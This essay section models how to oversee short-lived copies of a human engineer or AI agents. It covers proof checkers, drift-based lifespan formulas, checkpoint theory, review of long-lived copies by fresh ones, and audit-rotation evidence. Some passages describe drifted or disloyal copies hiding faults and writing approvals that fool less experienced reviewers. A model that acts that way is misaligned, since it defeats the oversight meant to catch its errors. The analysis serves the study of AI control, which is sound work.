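An automatic check makes a large difference to a project with many pieces. Suppose the railway's review has 100 pieces, a copy gets each one wrong 5% of the time, and the conclusion is sound only if every piece is right. Suppose also that the check never rejects good work, and that another copy redoes a piece whenever the check finds an error.

| Share of errors the check catches | Chance that all 100 pieces are right |
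|---|---|
| None | 0.6% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |
| All | 100% |

With a perfect check, the railway needs only about 105 attempts to get 100 correct pieces, and a bad worker only causes some delay. Without a check, its copies would have to be far more reliable than most people.

Lean comes very close to the last row when it checks proofs. The history of the classification shows what can happen when people work without such checks. According to Huxiu, mathematicians announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but it still had a gap, and filling it in 2004 took 1,221 pages. The faulty argument about the Unbalanced Group Theorem dates from 1986, so it stood for 40 years. Like the wrong line of code in the relay, it survived even though many capable people worked on the same project.

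Even Lean checks only whether a proof establishes its statement. It can't check whether the statement means what the author intended, and a mistake in the statement affects everything built on it. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that found only about 43% of proved statements faithful to the original mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem is easier to check because its final statement is one line long, and Anthropic could confirm that it matched the version already in Mathlib, Lean's main community library.

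For theorems without such a reference, Prove2Me has people approve the main goal, the definitions and the milestones. To make this easier, a separate agent reads only the Lean code and translates it back into ordinary mathematics. People then compare the translation with the original source.

An operator could have each new copy read the handover notes and explain the job as it understands it before starting work. Someone would then compare that explanation with the original assignment. This should catch an instruction that had become garbled over many handovers, but it would probably miss an earlier copy's sincere but overly generous opinion of the programmers.

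A project can also pass every check and still have serious faults that nobody checked for. After the Fermat project, Claude assessed its own proof, and Anthropic published the assessment with the timeline. Because agents proved each theorem separately, about 40% of the theorem statements in the proof files are exact copies of statements in other files. One basic lemma appears in more than 300. When the software later moved to a newer version of Lean, 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files needed individual repairs. Anthropic also removed the agents' comments before publication because they mixed mathematics with bookkeeping, so the proof is hard to read.

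A worker who expected to maintain the proof for years would have had reason to avoid some of this. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and other leading formalizers support a large coordinated effort but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Using AI doesn't inevitably lead to duplication, however. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced 16 million lines of algebraic geometry arranged as a single library, so other projects can import whatever they need.

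### Work without a checker

Philosophy and strategy have no proof checker like Lean. Suppose the food charity's copies divide up the question of whether to stop buying meat. One studies what pigs feel, another how farms treat them, and a third what would happen to families who live by raising animals. Other copies can check much of this against the evidence. But somebody has to weigh the suffering of pigs against the livelihoods of families, and no program can confirm that the conclusion follows from the three reports. Two copies might mean different things by "suffering", and the copy that combines their answers might never notice.

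Strategy has a different problem, because a plan is often tested only once, with results that appear years later. A copy that lives for a day never sees the results of its own advice. Its successors can read about them, but they will have trouble telling whether the advice was bad or the charity was unlucky.

Other copies could review the work instead. The Fermat project suggests that this would help, since the agents caught many false statements before they reached Lean. But even careful reviewers miss errors. About an hour and a half before the final theorem was verified, an agent discovered that it had approved another false claim because of a mistake in its algebra. It accepted the correction at once because the error was plain when it looked again. A copy that had misjudged the importance of family farms might have no such clear error to find, and the copies reviewing its work would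 tend to make the same misjudgment.

An operator can still divide such a project in part. Short-lived copies could check the calculations, look up the sources, and test whether each argument is valid given its premises. A copy with time to read all their findings could then do the weighing. This gives the most freedom to the copy with the least supervision, so the charity might have several people do that part separately and compare their conclusions.

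The railway's review can be only partly divided. Brief copies could split up a formal proof that the software never sends two trains towards each other, assuming that the track sensors behave as their manual describes. But a proof checker can't establish whether the sensors still behave that way on a freezing night. A copy with five hours and one module to check probably wouldn't think to ask, though one that had spent weeks reading maintenance records might.

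## How long a copy should run

An operator who uses short-lived copies has to decide how long to run each one. Longer runs leave more room for the copy's values to drift, but shorter runs waste time because each new copy has to catch up.

### A simple model

The model below is only an illustration. Suppose each copy of the railway's engineer lives for *L* hours and spends *c* of them catching up. Suppose also that drift does steadily growing harm, so that each hour of experience lowers the value of the copy's work by a fraction *k*. If *k* is 0.01, an hour's work is worth 20% less after 20 hours of experience. The average harm over a whole life is half the harm at the end, or *kL*/2, so an average hour of the copy's life is worth

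1 − *c*/*L* − *kL*/2.

A longer life reduces *c*/*L* and increases *kL*/2. The worth per hour is highest when these two losses are equal, at *L* = √(2*c*/*k*), where it is 1 − √(2*ck*). With two hours of catch-up and *k* = 0.01, the best life is 20 hours, worth 0.8 per hour. With eight hours of catch-up and the same *k*, it is 40 hours, worth 0.6 per hour.

| Length of life | Worth per hour with 2 hours of catch-up | Worth per hour with 8 hours of catch-up |
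|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 20 hours | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 40 hours | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 80 hours | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 160 hours | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Nobody has measured *k* for a human imitation, but moderate errors in estimating it matter little. An operator who thought *k* was a quarter of its true value would run copies for 40 hours instead of 20, and would still get 0.75 per hour. If the operator underestimated *k* by a factor of 100, they would run copies for 200 hours, and the copies would do slightly more harm than good.

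Anyone who recommends a particular length is implicitly guessing *k*, and the model can be used to work out that guess. The railway's 250-hour copies, with 25 hours of reading each, have the best length if *k* is 0.0008. The ten-hour copies, with two hours of reading, have the best length if *k* is 0.04, fifty times higher. People who disagree about these designs may disagree only about how fast drift happens.

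They may also disagree about how much damage drift does, since *k* covers both. Even slow drift is dangerous in an inspector who might hide a fatal fault. If *k* is so high that *c* × *k* reaches 0.5, no copy is worth running for any length of time, and the railway would have to cut the catch-up time or give the job to someone else.

### If drift is sudden

Computer operators have faced a similar choice for decades. When a machine fails during a long job, it loses all the work since its last saved state, but saving takes time too. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, showed that the best interval between saves is approximately

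√(2 × time to save × average time between failures).

Engineers have used the same rule for fifty years to choose how often a computer should save its work. Each save takes time, and each failure loses half an interval's work on average. For an IBM installation that took 15 seconds to save and averaged 14.7 hours between failures, the rule gave an interval of about 21 minutes. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler derivation. The same formula applies to copies, with catch-up time in place of saving time and 1/*k* in place of the time between failures.

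The comparison is limited because saving a computer's state preserves its progress, while resetting a copy destroys it. Young also assumed that failures happen at random and that the operator notices them almost immediately, and whether anyone notices a failure matters a great deal for copies.

Suppose the engineer has a one-in-1,000 chance each hour of suddenly becoming disloyal, instead of drifting gradually. If nobody notices, and each disloyal hour does the railway as much harm as ten good hours do good, the average harm is almost the same as with *k* = 0.01, so the best lifespan is still about 20 hours.

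If the railway notices immediately when a copy turns disloyal, it should replace copies only then. A fresh copy is just as likely to turn in its next hour as one that has worked for a month, so scheduled resets would not make disloyalty any rarer. With two hours of catch-up per replacement, resetting every 20 hours would use 10% of the copies' time, whereas replacing only disloyal copies would use about 0.2%. *A Revisit of Age-Based Replacement Models With Exponential Failure Distributions* (2022) describes the same result for machines, finding that the best age for planned replacement goes to infinity when the risk of failure is constant.

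According to *Adaptive Age Replacement* (Fox, 1966), planned replacement makes sense when the risk of failure rises with age and a failure is worse than a planned replacement. Copies could easily meet both conditions. The engineer's risk of failure would rise if disloyalty came from a friendship that deepened over weeks, and a disloyal copy could do damage before anyone replaced it.

Fox studied when to replace parts if the operator has to learn the risk of failure from experience. Replacing a part early avoids a failure, but the operator doesn't learn how long the part would have lasted. Fox thought someone who simply acted on the latest estimate should probably lean towards longer intervals, though it was unclear by how much. A railway that reset every copy after ten hours would not learn whether the fiftieth hour was dangerous unless it let a few test copies run longer.

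Hiroshima University's *When should long-running software be restarted?* describes a similar problem in ordinary software, which can become unstable as it runs. Researchers there developed a way to estimate the best restart time from observed data, without assuming how failures are distributed. An operator could use this approach for copies, but only after observing enough of them drift.

Late detection also affects how often a system should save. Saxena and colleagues consider a system that fails once an hour and takes one second to save. The best interval between saves is about 1.4 minutes if the operator notices errors quickly, but slightly more than two minutes if errors take two minutes to show up. With late detection, the newest saved state may already contain the error, so the operator also needs to keep older ones.

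A bad judgement can't get into the engineer's original snapshot, because nobody overwrites it, but it can get into the handover notes. If the railway saves a version of the notes every week and takes three weeks to recognise the bad judgement, the last three versions may all include it.

If drift levels off, as it did in some language model experiments, there may be no reason to reset copies. Suppose harm starts growing at 1% an hour, but a tenth of the existing drift fades every hour, so the harm never exceeds 10%. With two hours of catch-up, a 20-hour copy is worth about 0.84 per hour. A copy that runs for all 1,000 hours of the review is worth about 0.90, because catching up repeatedly would lose more value than the drift does.

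### The price of a trained snapshot

The railway could reduce catch-up time by starting its copies from a trained snapshot. Suppose *T* hours of training cut each copy's catch-up from eight hours to two. With *k* at 0.01 again, untrained copies are worth 0.6 per hour at best. Trained copies would be worth 0.8 if training caused no drift. But if it causes as much drift per hour as work does, every copy starts with *T* hours of drift and is worth only

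0.8 − 0.01*T*.

This is better than 0.6 only if the training takes less than 20 hours. Ten hours would give 0.7, but the 100 hours the railway's copy spent studying the signalling system would give −0.2, so the railway would be better off with untrained copies.

The break-even point is always the difference between the two best lengths of life, here 40 − 20 = 20 hours. Slower drift therefore allows more training. If *k* were 0.0004, the best lives would be 200 hours without training and 100 hours with it, so the break-even point would be 100 hours of training.

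The kind of training also matters, because studying manuals alone might change a copy's values less than working beside the programmers would. If an hour of study caused a tenth as much drift as an hour of work, the break-even point in the first example would rise from 20 hours to 200. The railway should therefore train its engineer on documents and simulated faults, away from the people whose work it will inspect.

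A vote among copies can't remove drift that came from their shared training, because every copy has it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training makes the engineer too trusting. If five copies start from the same trained snapshot, there is still a 10% chance that all of them are too trusting. Training the five separately would reduce the chance of a too-trusting majority to less than 1%, if their chances were independent, but it would take five training runs instead of one.

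Forethought suggests giving new information to a few copies and testing whether it changes their goals before many copies have to absorb it. The tests would have to detect changes that might be too subtle for the copies to notice.

### Combining short and long lives

An operator can choose a different run length for each job. In the model, with *k* at 0.01, the best run length for work that needs only half an hour of catch-up is ten hours, and the work is worth 0.9 per hour. This fits Forethought's advice to use frequent resets only for tasks that don't need much context over a long period.

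Someone has to identify those tasks in advance, which can be difficult because even a routine sensor check may depend on how the sensor behaved last winter.

For work that needs more context, Forethought would let some copies gain experience under the supervision of fresher ones. A researcher might think about a problem for a long time, but copies that had spent much less time on it would have to approve every new insight or design. These reviewers might not be able to tell whether each decision was good, but Forethought hopes they could prevent catastrophic ones.

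Even imperfect review could make long-lived copies much more attractive. The table is for a job that needs 25 hours of catch-up, with *k* = 0.01 and a review cost of 0.1 per hour.

| Share of harm that reviewers prevent | Best length of life | Worth per hour after the cost of review |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 71 hours | 0.29 |
| 50% | 100 hours | 0.40 |
| 90% | 224 hours | 0.68 |

The weakness is that newcomers can only stop harm they recognise. An experienced engineer who had grown fond of the programmers could write an approval that looked sound to someone with ten hours on the job. Forethought thinks tools for reading a system's internal workings might help. A supervisor could use them to watch for large changes in goals without seeing the argument that caused them, and so without being persuaded by it.

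Reviewers who see the argument may drift too. Forethought answers that a few unaffected reviewers could raise the alarm, and the institution could then reset both the reviewers and the copy they were testing. This works if the argument persuades only some of the reviewers, but reviewers from the same snapshot might all find it convincing.

The institution also has to decide what the reviewers should check. They could judge for themselves whether a copy still has the right values. Alternatively, a central authority could interpret those values, and reviewers would check whether the copy understands what the authority would want and means to do it. Forethought tentatively favours a central authority when the values are complicated, partly because a copy that is unsure can ask. The railway could have one panel decide which faults are serious, so that fifty copies don't each apply a slightly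 different standard. But a mistake by the panel would affect all fifty. Forethought suggests having several interpreters, who would settle their disagreements before anyone acted.

For its most important decisions, the panel could use fresh copies that hear the facts in different orders. If each of five copies needs eight hours of briefing, one decision requires 40 hours of briefing in total, which is too much for routine faults. Changing the order can show that it affected the decision, but it can't reveal a fact that every briefing left out.

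### Going back to the living person

All of these designs start from a snapshot that gets older. Suppose each year of new technology and regulations adds an hour to the engineer's catch-up time. After six years, the catch-up time would rise from two hours to eight, and the copies' best possible worth in the model would fall from 0.8 to 0.6. The railway could avoid this by taking a new snapshot of the engineer, who has lived through those years.

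*Alignment as uploading with more steps* gives another reason to keep returning to the original person. An emulation made from a single scan would have to keep studying the person just to maintain a perfect understanding of their goals. According to the post, even near-perfect agreement between the two would probably break down eventually, perhaps leaving an emulation that cares about the person only a little. New snapshots would address this more directly, because each would start from the person's current goals.

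Renewing the copy would also bring in changes the person has made through ordinary reflection, which a fixed snapshot leaves out, and would give the person regular chances to withdraw consent.

But living people also drift. The engineer might become bitter, fall ill or get used to the money the copies earn. A criminal who wanted to control every future copy would only have to bribe or threaten the engineer before the next scan. The railway would therefore have to repeat its tests on each new snapshot and keep the old snapshots in case the new one failed.

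Renewing the snapshot provides less when copies run faster. If copies run at 100 times human speed and the railway renews the snapshot every year, the person gains one year of experience while a continuously running position accumulates a century. A copy made from the new snapshot will know about the new regulations but very little of what earlier copies learned at work, and it will still have to get that knowledge from the notes or from training.

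Renewal may also be impossible for brain emulations. Current methods for mapping a brain's full wiring cut it into thin slices, so the person would not be alive to scan again. A learned imitator is easier to renew because it only needs new records of the person. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* proposes a program that keeps learning about a person and always acts on its best guess at their interests. The program would need to generalise well to new situations while still learning, which the post says requires a better theory than anyone has.

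### What happens when auditors have to move on

Human institutions that limit how long someone can stay in a job face the same trade-off. An audit partner, like the railway's engineer, inspects the work of people they get to know. In the United States, the partner in charge of a public company's audit must hand over after five years and stay away for another five. Regulators hope this prevents partners from becoming too close to their clients, and that a new partner will notice what the old one missed.

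*On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) used confidential regulatory data on 3,333 clients of six large audit firms, covering 3,852 changes of partner between 2008 and 2014. The five-year limit on a partner's term required 62% of these changes. On average, the researchers found no evidence that audits got worse as a partner's term went on. In accruals, the accounting estimates that managers can manipulate most easily, they could have detected a change as small as 0.07% of a company's total assets for each year of the term.

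The evidence that new partners noticed more problems was limited. Companies announced more corrections to past accounts in the first two years after a change, which suggests that new partners found old mistakes. But new misstatements were no less common in those years, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020). The article also covers a smaller study of 171 required changes, which found some signs that serious misstatements became more likely just after a handover. The researchers urged caution because the sample was small and misstatements were rare.

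A typical lead partner in the data of Gipper and colleagues spent 293 hours a year on a client, or nearly 1,500 hours over a five-year term. That is more than the railway's whole review. If copies drifted no faster per hour than these partners did, the railway might not need to reset its engineer at all. But the partners spread those hours over five years, went home every night and had other clients. Inspectors and other partners also reviewed their work, and they faced the threat of lawsuits, so the result is weak evidence about an unsupervised copy.

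Contrary evidence comes from China, where Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, found that auditors made companies adjust their accounts significantly more often in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. ACCA (2018), the accountants' professional body, reports no evidence that adjustments made in a partner's last year were reversed the year after, as might be expected if the new partners simply disagreed with the old ones.

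The same partner was still in charge during the increase in the last year, so partners may become more careful when they know that someone else is about to see their work. An operator could try to get the same effect by telling each copy that a fresh one will check its decisions. The effect might be weaker if the copy expects its successor to think exactly as it does.

A new audit partner starts with less knowledge of the client. Gipper and colleagues found that audits took substantially more hours in the first year after a change, and that hours then fell steadily as the partner learned the client's business. For large clients, the incoming partner seems to have spent time shadowing the outgoing one before taking over. A new copy could likewise overlap with its predecessor for a few hours and ask about anything missing from the notes. This would help it learn faster, but would also expose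 it to the copy most likely to have drifted.

In the published version of their study, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz found that handovers were more disruptive when several members of an audit team were new to the client. Lennox recounts in *Auditor tenure and rotation* that the US General Accounting Office studied a more drastic option, replacing the whole audit firm. It concluded in 2003 that this might not be the most efficient way to improve audits, partly because the new firm would lack the old one's knowledge. An operator with a team of copies would probably do better to reset them at different times.

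More than a third of the partner changes in the 2017 study happened before the five-year limit. When an early change had no ordinary explanation, such as retirement or promotion, the client was more likely to have misstated its accounts in the year before. This suggests that audit firms remove some partners when an audit goes wrong, without waiting for the limit. Operators could also retire a copy early, but only if its drift caused visible mistakes.

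Replacing an audit partner differs from resetting a copy in two ways. First, a new partner has different habits and blind spots. A fresh copy has none of its predecessor's friendships, but it has the same blind spots, so it will probably find fewer old mistakes than a new partner would. Second, the departing partner keeps their memories. They can still answer questions about a strange entry in the accounts, and they can use what they learned with their next client. A reset erases that experience. Audit studies therefore probably make resets look better than they are.

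An operator could recover some of that expertise by storing old copies and restarting one when its successor has a question. The railway's new engineer could then ask why an earlier copy had been suspicious of a module. But if the earlier copy had also grown fond of the programmers, that loyalty might still influence the review through its answer.
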